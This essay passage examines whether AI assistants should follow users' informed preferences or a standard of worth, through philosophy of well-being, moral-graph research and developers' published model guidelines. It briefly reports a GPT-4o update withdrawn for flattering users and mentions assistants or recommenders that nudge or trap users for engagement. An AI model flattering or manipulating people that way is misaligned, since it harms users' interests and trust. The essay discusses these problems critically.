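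### The norms of an assistant's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues try to make agreement easier by narrowing what people have to agree about. They think an AI system should meet the standards appropriate to its role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. People who disagree about how to live may still agree about what makes a good travel agent. For a general-purpose system, the relevant standard is the ideal of a good assistant.

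In their view, developers already train models this way but describe it badly. Raters who compare two answers usually judge how well each one follows an instruction or avoids harm, not which one they would enjoy more. Their choices are therefore evidence about a standard for answers, and a reward model trained on them estimates how good a response is as an assistant's answer. That may differ from how much the response improves the user's life.

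Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think informed preferences deal well with changes in values that come from learning. An assistant can try to work out what a person would want with better information or after more reflection. But they call this approach only a "partial solution" because values also change when people drift, commit themselves to new ways of life, or adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings, and the later preferences need not be better informed than the earlier ones.

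Suppose the viewer wanted to spend his evenings learning the piano at thirty, but wants to spend them watching humiliations at forty. He knew the relevant facts about both pastimes at both ages. An assistant instructed to satisfy his informed preferences wouldn't know which of the two to satisfy. If it always satisfies his current preferences, it may gain by nudging him towards ones that are easy to satisfy. If it also gives weight to his past and future preferences, somebody has to choose the weights. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that designers need some account of which changes in preference are legitimate, and they admit that there is no obvious way to provide one.

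Their good assistant does several things that an assistant built to satisfy preferences might not. It stays uncertain about what the person wants, and it helps them understand the options in a hard choice without pretending to know which is best. It recognises that a person's values can take priority over an immediate request, and it leaves room for those values to change without manipulating them. It also considers other people, so it might talk an angry user out of hurting someone, and might refuse to help with the harm directly.

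If the viewer has said that he wants to become kinder, and the shows with the humiliations seem to be making him crueller, this assistant has a reason to mention it. If he has no aim that the shows conflict with, the assistant's role gives it little reason to object, because a human assistant who commented on an employer's television habits every night would be bad at the job.

But a friend who never commented might be a bad friend. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, expect people to use assistants as counsellors and companions, and even to consult them when choosing life goals. If the viewer asks his assistant what he should do with his evenings, it can't answer by following his instructions, because he is asking for advice. To decide whether it should answer as a butler or as a friend would, people need some idea of which would be better for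 him. Gabriel and colleagues leave such decisions to fair deliberation in society, which should produce laws, norms and ethical standards suited to each domain and balance the claims of users, developers and everyone else. That may well be the right way to decide, but the people deliberating will still have to discuss what is good for users.

### Eliciting values with a moral graph

Most research on aligning AI with human values avoids this discussion. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on the subject and found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences instead. An exception is *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024), which proposes a way to collect values directly and arrange them in a "moral graph".

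They follow the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining a value as a criterion that someone uses to make a choice and that is not merely instrumental. If you are choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend, you may want it to be open and to be quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion is a value, because it reflects something you care about for its own sake.

Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method with 500 Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions someone might ask a chatbot. The questions came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old refused to do his homework, and a person asking what weapons the January 6th rioters had used.

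A chatbot running on GPT-4 then asked what an AI should consider when answering. If a participant replied with a slogan, the chatbot asked what good thing the slogan was meant to protect, or asked about a time when the participant had lived by it or a person they admired. It turned the answers into a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of the things a person pays attention to when making a choice based on that value. About 97% of participants ended up with a card, including some who began with "Abortion is murder".

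GPT-4 also wrote short stories in which a fictional person moves from one participant's value to another's. Each participant read three of these stories and answered yes, no or not sure when asked whether the person had become wiser. When a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second for that kind of situation. The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. The median participant took 15 minutes.

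Klingefjord and colleagues looked for the wisest values with PageRank, an algorithm designed to rank web pages by the links between them. It passes support from each value to the values people judged wiser, so if some people judge A wiser than B and others judge D wiser than A, D also benefits from the support for A. The researchers compare this to filling a job by asking everyone for the best person they know, then asking those people the same question, and so on.

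They hoped this would bring out the values of people with relevant experience, and in one case it did. In the 60 conversations where participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy", which appeared in 22%. As the researchers added more participants' judgments, this value rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly in a simple vote count.

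About 89% of participants felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position, even if others had judged a different value wiser. The graph had only one small cycle, which suggests that the judgments were fairly coherent. This is a lot of agreement for a question as divisive as abortion.

The results are better evidence that people accept the graph than that the values at the top are wise. GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each transition look like a gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. Researchers could test this by writing equally persuasive stories in which the same characters move in the opposite direction and checking whether readers still approve. Klingefjord and colleagues also left training a model on the graph for later work, so the results don't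 show how an AI trained on it would behave.

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) extend the idea from chatbots to companies, markets and governments. They object that a platform reduces a user's wish for meaningful connection to "daily active users", which a market then reduces to quarterly revenue, so most of the wish's meaning is lost. They want all these institutions to use "thick models of value", which record why people care about something and how their values fit together. Their main case study is the moral graph.

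Edelman and colleagues also describe "value-stewardship agents". If a user asks for help with healthy living, such an agent would find out what the user cares about in health, such as vitality or joy in movement, instead of only trying to improve their blood tests. On a larger scale, an intermediary could negotiate for thousands of consumers and pay companies according to how much those consumers' lives improved by their own standards. Edelman and colleagues concede that thick models are still mostly theoretical, and that one open problem is how to distinguish genuine moral help from subtle manipulation.

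### Whether judgments of wisdom bring in a standard of worth

Klingefjord and colleagues define wisdom in a way that seems to avoid any outside standard. A person considers one value wiser than another, in some situation, if they no longer need the second once they have learned to choose by the first. The new value might clarify what was important about the old one, or balance it against something else that matters. For example, a father who used to insist on obedience might come to think that he had really cared about his son's ability to manage his own time. He judges the new value by what he already cared about, much as Lonnie could correct his wish for milk by recalling that he wanted to feel better.

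Edelman and colleagues defend the approach in the same way. They accept that protecting people from their values getting worse requires a stance on which values are better, but they want to identify improvements "from the perspective of the valuer". They compare their models to a grammar, which limits the form of a sentence without dictating its content. On this account, designers decide what can count as a value but leave people to choose which values to have.

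However, the form already excludes a lot. Edelman and colleagues want to separate values such as love, responsibility and community from tastes, passing fads and addictions. The viewer's pleasure in humiliations looks like a taste. If the chatbot asked him what he pays attention to when he chooses a programme, he might mention surprise, comic timing and relief after a long day. The chatbot might well class these as only means to an enjoyable evening and leave them off his card. His affection for his friends would easily qualify as a value. So the method could rank an evening with friends above the show without anyone arguing that the show is worthless. Heathwood would object that an enjoyable evening is good for the viewer even if it expresses nothing he wants to honour or cherish.

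Klingefjord and colleagues also say that values matter most in choices where people see some options as higher or lower, or as "noble or base". Critics of the informed-preference view use the same vocabulary. The researchers can correctly reply that the participants, not the designers, decide what is base, but ordinary people can apply a standard of worth just as philosophers can.

The participants who read the stories appear to be doing this. One story might describe a man who used to choose his evenings by how hard they made him laugh, and who now notices whether he is laughing with people or at them. A reader who thinks he has become wiser is judging that his new way of choosing is better than his old one. She is not reporting a desire of her own, since she may not care how either of them spends their evenings. If most readers agree with her, the arrow will count against the viewer's way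 of choosing, even though the viewer has never made the transition and might reject it.

The moral graph seems to bring in a standard of worth, drawn from many people's judgments about particular situations. It differs from an objective list mainly in where its authority comes from. Fletcher lists friendship because he thinks it is good for people, whereas the graph ranks one value above another because most participants agreed, after reading a story, that it was wiser.

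### Paternalism

One objection to applying a standard of worth to the viewer, whether a philosopher's or a majority's, is that it treats an adult as a child. He knows the facts and harms nobody, and keeping the shows from him for his own good interferes with his life based on a judgment he rejects. John Stuart Mill thought people should be free to act as they wish unless they harm someone else. Gabriel mentions this principle as one way to combine respect for users' instructions with limits on what an AI will do.

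The objection is stronger against an AI company than against a disapproving neighbour, because the company's judgment may affect hundreds of millions of people. Judgments about baseness have also often been wrong. For example, majorities have often called other people's sexual lives degrading and been mistaken about what was good for those people. The viewer could reasonably worry that a committee's opinion of his television habits is no more reliable.

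But an assistant can act on a standard of worth in several ways, some of which interfere more than others. It might refuse to supply the humiliations. This is a minor inconvenience if he can find them elsewhere, as when a bookshop doesn't stock a novel, but close to a ban if the assistant controls everything he watches. It might leave them out of its suggestions until he asks for them. He loses almost nothing this way, although defaults can have a large effect on people who don't bother to change them. Or it might play them and tell him once that it thinks he would be better off seeing a friend. This leaves the choice with him and gives him a reason to consider, but repeating the remark every night would pressure him.

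Users draw similar distinctions. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that people often separated what an AI should do "by default" from what it should do "if requested", and they point out that a comparison between two answers can't record this distinction. Someone may want humiliations to be available on request but not want an assistant to suggest them to people who haven't asked.

The paternalism objection is therefore strong against refusing and rather weak against a single piece of advice.

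Another reply is that supplying whatever people rate highly also shapes them. Edelman and colleagues give the example of recommendation systems that maximise engagement and trap people in compulsive scrolling at the expense of their deeper goals. An assistant that puts humiliations at the top of the screen every night for a year may well strengthen the viewer's taste for them, even if nobody intends it. Designers still influence the viewer if they refuse to think about what is good for him.

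This is a good answer to the claim that following ratings is neutral, but it does not show that designers may steer people towards whatever they consider worthwhile. Changing someone's tastes on purpose because you disapprove of them is still different from changing them as a side effect of giving him what he asks for. Designers who want to do neither could let viewers set their own limits or vary the order in which programmes appear.

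### What developers tell their assistants to do

The largest developers have already had to take positions on this. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to care about users' long-term well-being as well as their immediate requests, and not to flatter people or optimise for engagement. Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone we go back to because they improve our lives and not because we feel compelled to.

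Anthropic mixes several of the accounts discussed so far. It considers a user's reliance on Claude acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection, which is close to an informed-preference test. But it also tells Claude to draw on humanity's accumulated wisdom about being a good presence in someone's life. It says that people generally regard flattery, manipulation and encouraging isolation as corrosive, and honesty, real connection and support for a person's growth as signs of care. Anthropic supports this short list of goods and bads by appealing to common understanding rather than a theory of well-being. It also counts moralising and paternalism as disrespectful, and wants Claude to lean towards a user's autonomy when a legal activity endangers only the user. Under these rules Claude would presumably find the viewer his programmes, and might encourage him to see his friends if he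 said he was lonely.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, has a more explicit rule about advice. In the 2025 versions, if a request seems to conflict with the user's own broader or long-term goals, the assistant should briefly point this out and then respect the user's decision. The standard is what the user is already trying to achieve. The Spec also has a rule against flattering users, a problem that became public in April 2025 when OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update for being too agreeable. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. It had written in a post that August that it cared less about how long people spent in ChatGPT than about whether they had done what they came to do.

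Adult content tests these commitments more directly, because people usually object to it as base. Under the same versions of the Spec, OpenAI's models were by default not to produce erotica outside contexts such as art or science, but OpenAI had been considering whether to allow more in age-appropriate settings since the first version in 2024. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that verified adults could get erotica from ChatGPT that December, under the principle "treat adult users like adults". When critics objected, he replied that OpenAI was not "the elected moral police of the world" and compared the plan to society's age limits for films. He added that OpenAI would still forbid things that harm others and would treat users in a mental health crisis differently.

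This argument combines the case against paternalism with an appeal to a standard society has already accepted. It doesn't depend on erotica being good for anyone. OpenAI later postponed the launch into 2026, saying it needed to get better at estimating users' ages, and in March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that the company had shelved the plan indefinitely. A company can hold back erotica because it can't reliably identify children, or because it worries about vulnerable users, without believing that erotica is bad for a well-informed adult. So neither the plan nor the decision to shelve it is good evidence that OpenAI has a view about which pleasures are worth having.

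### Fair agreement among people with bad values

Critics of agreed standards argue that a fair procedure only passes on the values of the people who take part. For example, most people in a country might enjoy broadcasts in which guards humiliate unwilling prisoners, and might vote in a fair election that AI assistants should supply these broadcasts. The fairness of the vote would not make the broadcasts any less harmful to the prisoners.

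Gabriel does not think wide support within a society is enough. He thinks designers may need to build in constraints against oppressive practices even when they are popular, which is one of his reasons for seeking a global consensus. The critic can answer that most of the world might approve of the broadcasts too. But Gabriel's approach also starts from the conviction that people are free and equal, and nobody who took this seriously would let a majority enjoy the prisoners' misery. People behind the veil of ignorance would also reject the broadcasts, since they might turn out to be prisoners. These replies work because Gabriel assumes something about morality that doesn't depend on a vote. This assumption is much more modest than a full theory of the good, and most of his readers will share it.

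Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise the same problem for ratings. If most raters don't notice that an image demeans some group, a model trained on their average judgment will keep producing such images. Suppose nine raters out of ten call an image harmless, and the tenth, who belongs to the group it demeans, objects. The image passes under majority rule but fails if the people most affected have a veto. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that developers sometimes use rules that include such a veto. They also insist that a rule for combining ratings is only a means of meeting some standard of what is right, not the standard itself.

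All these protections are for people whom others might harm. Suppose that everyone in the country loves the viewer's kind of show, and that the performers are willing and well paid. There is no victim to veto the show, nobody's freedom or equality is at stake, and someone behind the veil has nothing to fear. If everyone also thinks it wise to spend their evenings laughing at humiliations, the moral graph will record that view. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that their method can't go beyond the wisdom people already have. A critic who believes that these evenings do nobody any good will conclude that the whole country is mistaken about its own good, and that anyone who follows any of these fair procedures will endorse the mistake.

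A defender can reply that agreement is meant to settle how assistants may treat people, not what is good for them. A fair trial authorizes a court to punish someone, but it doesn't make that person guilty. Similarly, a fair agreement might permit an assistant to play the humiliations even if they are bad for everyone who watches. This position is consistent and probably the best one for someone who has to release a product to people with different values.

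Fair agreement is less useful to a designer who wants a system to learn what is good for the viewer. If the designer makes fair agreement the value criterion in Petersen's formula, the system will learn which ways of treating the viewer other people can accept. This is evidence of what is good for him only if fair agreement tends to favour what is good for people, and the designer can't check that without some other way of telling what is good for people.

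## Whether correcting desires already presupposes a standard of worth

An informed-preference theorist would tell this designer to find out what the viewer would want if he knew more. Correcting his desires this way already assumes that some desires are a better guide to a person's good than others, even though it only gives him facts and so seems to avoid judging whether humiliations are worth watching. If the only way to defend that assumption is to say what is good for people, then the theory relies on the kind of standard it was supposed to replace.

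### Enoch's watch

David Enoch makes this charge in *Why Idealize?* (2005), using the example of a watch. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to change your watch's battery and clean its mechanism, because the time doesn't depend on your watch and a well-kept watch is more likely to show it. But if the time were simply whatever your watch showed, a new battery would be pointless, because a slow watch would be just as right as a fast one. In Enoch's words, "whatever the reading would be, that would be the right reading" (quoted in Sobel, *Subjectivism and Idealization*, 2009).

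Informed-preference theorists hold that desires make things good for a person, rather than detect what is already good. Enoch compares them to people whose watches determine what time it is. They can't say that information makes desires more accurate, because their theory leaves no independent fact about a person's good for desires to match. A theory based on actual desires avoids this problem but gives the wrong answer about anyone who is mistaken, such as Ron, who asks for the useless medicine. A theory based on informed desires gives better answers, but Enoch suspects that its defenders added the information requirement to get the answers they already wanted.

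Enoch considers other explanations. The philosopher David Lewis suggested that correcting desires matches the way people ordinarily justify their choices. Someone who can't decide whether to take a job will try to imagine what it would be like, and will trust her wishes more afterward. Enoch agrees that people do this, but he thinks they do it because they believe, perhaps wrongly, that imagining the job helps them see how good it already is.

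He exempts from his argument theorists who think our ordinary beliefs about value are confused and who offer informed desire as a replacement that keeps the useful part of those beliefs. Sobel points out that Brandt and Railton both presented their accounts this way, so two of the main targets are exempt.

### Sobel's reply

Sobel also replies more directly that the correction does aim at independent facts, but these are facts about what an option would be like, not how good it would be. His example is a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. She wants the marriage she imagines, which isn't the one she would get. If she learned what the actual marriage would be like and still wanted it, her desire would be for that marriage. We can prefer this informed desire without first deciding whether the marriage would be good for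 her.

Sobel compares correcting desires to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers clean her palate between flavours, keep her about equally hungry throughout, and vary the order so that a trace of toothpaste doesn't always spoil the same flavour. They can do this double-blind, with no idea which flavour she will prefer and no belief about which she ought to prefer. He adds that full information would be a poor choice for anyone who wanted to rig a theory, since critics often complain that nobody can tell what a fully informed person would want.

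Enoch also argues that if a person's good must not be alien to her, it should depend on her actual desires. But people rarely feel alienated from what they would want if they knew more. Sobel points out that it would be strange for a visitor to refuse to ask locals about restaurants for fear that their answers would give her alien desires. A theory that counts every actual desire also has to count the ones a person already wishes she didn't have. Enoch was not convinced and published a further reply, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

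Sobel seems to have shown that there can be a reason to prefer informed desires even if nothing is good independently of desire. If the viewer picks a programme because the listings describe it wrongly, we don't need a theory of worth to discount his choice. But this reason applies only to information about the options, and most theorists also correct for other things. Harsanyi, for instance, requires the person to be calm. A woman who is furious with her brother may know exactly what it would be like never to speak to him again. The accuracy of her forecast doesn't settle whether to count what she wants tonight or what she will want on Sunday. Sobel accepts that this reason supports a correction only to the extent that the correction ensures an accurate forecast.

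In the ice cream test, the testers keep the woman equally hungry for each tasting, but they also have to decide how hungry. She might prefer chocolate before lunch and lemon sorbet after it, though she knows what she is eating both times. Arthur Ripstein, whom Sobel quotes, thinks that nobody can choose between possible corrections without looking at their results, and that judging the results takes an independent standard. This seems too strong. A restaurant deciding which dessert to serve should run the test after dinner, and it can see this without judging which flavour is better. It is much harder to say what the equivalent of "after dinner" would be for someone choosing how to live.

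### Knowing what every life is like

On a full-information theory, the person needs an accurate forecast of every option, including whole lives. Four philosophers have argued that such a forecast is impossible or wouldn't help, though one of them, Sobel, still thinks informed-desire theories are the most plausible available.

Velleman objects that people can represent the same facts vividly in many ways. Suppose Brandt's professor, who is deciding whether to leave Harvard for Los Angeles, would have to drive for ninety minutes each working day. He could read that figure, or calculate that it comes to nearly fourteen full days over 220 working days. He could watch a film of the drive shot through a windscreen in August, or hear from a colleague who loves the drive because she listens to so many novels. All of these are accurate, and they might well lead him to different decisions. If he goes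 through them all, his decision may depend on how long he spends on each. So telling him to represent the facts vividly doesn't specify one state of mind, and Brandt's test may not have one result.

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the whole approach is unworkable. One of his examples is comparing a person's possible first kisses. Her fully informed self would have to experience each one, but after a few she could no longer find out what the next would have been like for someone who had never been kissed. If we wiped her memory each time, every kiss could feel like the first, but she would have nothing to compare it with. If we restored her memories at the end, she would be judging the kisses as a very experienced woman.

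The difficulty extends well beyond the kissing example. A harvest festival may be the great event of the year for someone who has never left her village, but an adviser who remembers living in five capital cities may be unable to feel its importance. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's explanation that the limitations these theories remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

*Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati 1995) raises a related doubt about whether one person could take in so many lives and still compare them. Suppose a woman could become either a nun or a trial lawyer. To know the lawyer's life from the inside, she has to relish winning an argument, but to know the nun's, she may have to stop caring about winning. She can't do both at once, and if she does them in turn, she will compare the two lives with whatever temperament she has at the end. We could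 give her a third temperament for the comparison, but we would have to choose it. Rosati also doubts that the actual woman would recognise the resulting person's judgments as authoritative.

Loeb takes this last worry further. Railton's adviser chooses on behalf of his actual self, but Loeb thinks he would be so different from that person that it is hard to see why his wishes should matter to that person's good. The viewer's adviser, for example, might remember living ten thousand lives, including those of a surgeon, a hermit and several people who kept watching humiliations until they died. He would know everything about the viewer's tastes but might feel only mild, detached concern for the viewer.

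Perhaps we can stipulate that the adviser cares about the viewer. But if he does this by trying to work out what would be good for the viewer, the theory explains the viewer's good by a wish that already depends on it. Railton avoids this circle by supposing that the adviser is about to take the viewer's place, which gives him a selfish reason to choose well. But the adviser has still lived ten thousand lives, and he may dread that television set for reasons that would not matter to the viewer.

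Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, adds that an adviser can't reasonably want us to want something if it would be irrational for us to want it. He can therefore ask of us only what he could reliably convey. Suppose the adviser knows that the viewer would come to love Byzantine chant. If he can't tell the viewer anything that would make it rational for the viewer to want to hear some, he can't reasonably want the viewer to want it.

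Theorists also have to say which facts "full information" includes. Fumagalli mentions Alexander Sarch's point that the theory becomes unilluminating if those facts include the true theory of welfare. The adviser could then look up what was good for the viewer and want him to have it, and the adviser's wishes wouldn't explain anything. Sobel's version avoids this because he asks only for facts about what the options are like. But critics who think that being degrading is part of what a show is like won't accept where he draws the boundary.

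### Asking for less

Fumagalli calls the demand for complete information extreme and untenable, and his more modest conditions avoid most of the problems that Sobel, Rosati and Loeb raise. For example, a man who has read fair descriptions of three restaurants is still the same person, and he can choose one without remembering any other lives.

Velleman's objection still applies, because even a single fact about tonight's programme can be presented in several ways. A theorist who doesn't require all the facts also has to say which ones to leave out.

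The economists Ben McQuillin and Robert Sugden say that the ideas of complete information and unlimited cognition are "inescapably normative". Fumagalli admits that, on his own version too, researchers who try to work out people's informed preferences typically rely on assumptions about what welfare is. He thinks this is because welfare is a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "cruel" does. Anyone who says that a person is doing well relies on such assumptions, whatever their theory. This reply is reasonable, since a hedonist also has to decide that pleasure is what counts.

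He also denies that his theory needs a complete list of what is good for people. He distinguishes the fundamental constituents of welfare from intermediate ones, which are good for someone in themselves but only because of their relation to something more fundamental. For example, friendship could be part of a woman's good, not just a means to it, because having friends satisfies her informed preferences. A theorist can therefore accept many of the goods on Fletcher's list without conceding that the list explains anything.

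Fumagalli's defence of his particular conditions is weaker. He argues that satisfying well-informed and consistent preferences tends to give people "higher welfare-relevant payoffs". This sounds like a claim about cause and effect, but Enoch would ask what the payoffs consist in. If they consist in satisfying informed preferences, the claim is true by definition. If they consist in health or happiness, the argument assumes that these are good for people whether or not they want them.

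But some of the work he cites suggests a better interpretation. It concerns people who fail to reach their own goals because they are badly informed, and people whose preferences are circular. Suppose a woman prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea, and will pay a penny to swap any drink for one she likes better. She can pay for three swaps and end up with the drink she started with. She is then three pence worse off by her own standards, and we can see this without a theory of the good.

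Donald Hubin builds a theory on this idea. He counts only what people already want for its own sake, and uses information only to find the means to it. Enoch replies that excluding all of people's other desires also needs a defence. In any case, neither Hubin's theory nor this reading of Fumagalli would change what the viewer wants, because he already wants the humiliations for their own sake and knows how to find them.

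### When good procedures disagree

Suppose a designer gives the viewer accurate information in two short films. One shows how the humiliation shows are made, including the writers, rehearsals and comic timing. The other follows a month of the viewer's dinners with his friends. If he sees the film about the shows first, he may listen more critically to the jokes at the dinners and find the dinners slow. If he sees the dinners first, he may miss his friends while watching the other film. He ends up with the same facts either way, but he might prefer the shows in one case and the dinners in the other, and neither preference would rest on a mistake. With ten films, the designer could choose from 3,628,800 orders, and she could also vary the films' lengths.

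More facts may not settle which preference to count. If Hume is right that we can't work out from facts alone what to want for its own sake, we also can't work out from facts alone which of two such wants to keep.

The designer could ask the viewer how he would like to be informed, which is respectful and fits the spirit of the theory. But he may have no view, or he may ask to see only films that flatter his taste. He might choose differently if he knew more about the ways of informing people, but to find out, she would have to choose a way of informing him about them, which raises the same problem again. Checking which procedure he approves of afterwards doesn't help much, because people who have spent a year in a commune are often glad they did, as are people who have spent a year in the army, and each group may pity the other.

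She could also try many procedures and see whether they agree. If the viewer would rather have dinner with his friends on his birthday whatever he is shown and in whatever order, she can be fairly confident about his birthday without choosing between procedures. Bernheim and Rangel apply this rule to choices that vary with the layout of a screen. Where the procedures disagree, an informed-preference theorist can say that neither evening is better for him. That isn't absurd, since many good concepts have unclear cases, but the theory may then give an assistant no advice about an ordinary evening.

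Even this rule requires her to decide which procedures to try. If she includes a month of chanting slogans, the procedures will rarely agree about anything. She will want to exclude the chanting because it is indoctrination, but requiring accuracy alone won't exclude it, since every slogan might be true. She could exclude methods that would work equally well for any message, but that would also cast doubt on how people come to love the food they grew up with, since they would probably have come to love some other food in the same way.

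### What the designer has to decide

In practice, she has to decide which facts the assistant shows the viewer, in what order and for how long. In Petersen's terms these decisions are part of the value criterion, so the assistant can't learn them from the viewer's logs. (Researchers who give raters more information before asking for their ratings have to make the same decisions.)

Following the obvious rule of showing him the relevant facts requires her to decide what they should be relevant to. If she shows him research on friendship and mood but leaves out how pleasant it can be to laugh alone after a long day, she has probably already decided that friendship matters more. A company that sold the shows would probably include that pleasure and leave out the research.

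Equal time doesn't make the choice neutral either. If the viewer divides an hour equally between television and friends, friends get thirty minutes. If she counts humiliation shows, documentaries and quiz shows as separate options, friends get fifteen. Someone has to decide how to divide up the options, and her final preference could depend on that decision.

If no such choice is neutral, the assistant discovers what the viewer wants after a particular course of information, and its designers can't claim that this is simply what he really wants. They should be able to say what the course was and why they chose it, and they should check whether small changes to it would reverse the result. If he would go back to the humiliations after seeing the two films in the other order, the assistant has very weak grounds for suggesting dinner.

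The designer needs a standard that the viewer's preferences didn't supply. This doesn't prove critics of the informed-preference view right, because needing to choose a standard isn't evidence that one choice is objectively correct. Similarly, no flat map of the Earth can get both angles and areas right everywhere, so mapmakers choose between them according to what the map is for. Sailors need accurate angles, and someone comparing the sizes of countries needs accurate areas. The need to choose doesn't show that there is one true way to flatten the globe, but it doesn't make all maps equally good either, since one that puts Madrid north of Paris is wrong.

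The designer can choose in a similar way. She might pick a course of information because the viewer asked for it or has only ten minutes, or because most users would accept it as fair. None of these reasons depends on whether humiliations are worth watching. Even if she chose the films because she thinks friendship is worth more than humiliation, that would only show that she has a view about worth, which could be mistaken.

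Critics could derive an objective standard from this only by arguing that some ways of informing people are better because they lead people to want what is worth wanting. That argument already requires a way of telling what is worth wanting, which critics must defend on other grounds, as Fletcher and Rice try to do. An informed-preference theorist can reject the argument and accept that some questions about the viewer's good have no answer, or that the answer depends partly on how one chooses to inform him. This is harder to accept for those who hoped to define a person's good by prediction alone than for Fumagalli, who already admits making evaluative assumptions in his theory.

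## Whether base desires disappear with information and experience

Much of this would matter less in practice if people who knew the alternatives well nearly always gave up watching humiliations for something better. An informed-preference theorist could then treat most base desires as products of ignorance, and a designer could correct for it without first deciding what is worth wanting. The viewer's desire is assumed to survive information and experience, but many real base desires might not.

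In *Utilitarianism*, Mill held that one pleasure is more desirable than another if all or almost all of the people who have experienced both decidedly prefer it, and don't do so out of moral obligation. He was confident that people who know and can enjoy both higher and lower pleasures prefer a life that uses their higher faculties, such as intellect and imagination, even if it brings more discontent. He thought a fool might disagree, but only because the fool knows just his own side of the question.

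It isn't obvious how much this predicts. Ben Davies, writing on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, separates two readings. The first is that people would never trade any amount of a higher pleasure for any amount of a lower one, even if they had plenty of the higher left. This is almost certainly false, since even scholars interrupt their work to eat. The second is that people would never trade away their capacity for higher pleasures. This is more plausible, but it is consistent with the viewer continuing to watch humiliations, as long as he would refuse an operation that left him unable to enjoy his friends, which he presumably would.

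In *Recent Critics of Mill's Qualitative Hedonism*, Saunders defends a milder reading of Mill, on which quality and quantity both count and people can trade one against the other. Two critics, Michael Hauskeller and Kristin Schaupp, object that most people wouldn't renounce chocolate or sex even for larger amounts of reading or opera. Saunders replies that Mill never tried to prove that people prefer the higher pleasures. Mill's opponents already believed it, and he wanted to show only that a hedonist could believe it too. On this reading Mill avoids a bad argument, but he also offers very little evidence that base desires disappear with information and experience.

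Mill knew that people often choose lower pleasures over higher ones, and he gave two explanations. Some people give in to temptation and take the nearer good even though they know it is worth less, as when they ruin their health for a bodily pleasure. Others were enthusiastic about everything noble when they were young but lost the ability to enjoy it because they lacked time, opportunity or suitable company. Mill doubted that anyone who could still enjoy both kinds of pleasure had ever "knowingly and calmly preferred the lower".

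These explanations leave Mill's test open to the charge that it is circular. If the viewer prefers watching humiliations to having dinner with friends, Mill can say that the viewer is weak or can no longer enjoy the dinner. But if the only evidence for either claim is that preference, nobody who has it can count as a competent judge, and the judges agree only because Mill has disqualified everyone who disagrees.

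The charge is fair unless we can detect weakness and lost capacity separately, but often we can. We could ask the viewer in the morning what he would like to watch that evening, or offer him a lock for the television. We could also see whether he enjoys the dinners he goes to. If he turned down the lock, enjoyed the dinners as much as his friends did, and still usually picked humiliations, he would be a counterexample to Mill's prediction.

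Even if the prediction were right about most people, it would not settle what is good for the rest. Mill lets the majority decide when competent judges differ, but on the informed-preference view the viewer's good depends on what he himself would want. If 95 informed people in 100 chose dinner, the theory would still imply that humiliations were good for the other five.

### Weak self-control

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model Mill's first exception mathematically. Their user has impulsive "system 1" preferences and reflective "system 2" preferences. If an item appeals to system 1, the user goes on to the next item. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to leave. They compare this user to a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps while hoping that the host won't refill it.

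The user's expected benefit from a visit, S, and the expected number of items consumed, T, are

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

where v is the average value of an item to system 2, W is the value of spending the same time elsewhere, q is the probability after each item that system 2 wants more, and p is the probability that an item hooks system 1. The first part of S is what the user gains while he still wants to be there, and the second is what he loses by staying on afterwards. If S would be negative, he doesn't visit at all.

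Take a site of short clips with v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.8. If no clip hooks system 1, the user watches 5 clips on average and gains 2.5. If the site makes its clips more "moreish", so that p is 0.5, he watches 6 and gains only 1.5. If it instead makes them interesting for longer, raising q to five sixths and leaving p at zero, he also watches 6 but gains 3. The site records six clips in both cases. If q stays at 0.8 and p rises above 0.5, his visits lengthen until he watches 7.5 clips and gains nothing. If p rises any further, he quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the setting that maximises time on the site always leaves the user with no net benefit.

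So an assistant could be badly wrong if it infers what viewers want from the long evenings they spend watching humiliations. But Kleinberg and colleagues assume without argument that system 2's preferences are the person's "actual" ones, and their model can't be used to test this. The model also gives no grounds for criticizing a desire that system 2 shares. If a viewer wants the humiliations on reflection, the model represents this as a high v.

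In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tried to measure how much of their actual use people would rather avoid. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram adverts and recorded the time they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group got a tool for setting daily limits on each app, which in most cases they couldn't override immediately. Nobody paid them to use it, but 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept those limits into the final weeks. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day per person, or 16%, over twelve weeks. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to have the tool for three weeks.

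Ignorance is a poor explanation for this, because people who pay to be stopped have a fairly good idea of what they would otherwise do. The control group underestimated its future use, but only by about six minutes a day, or 4%.

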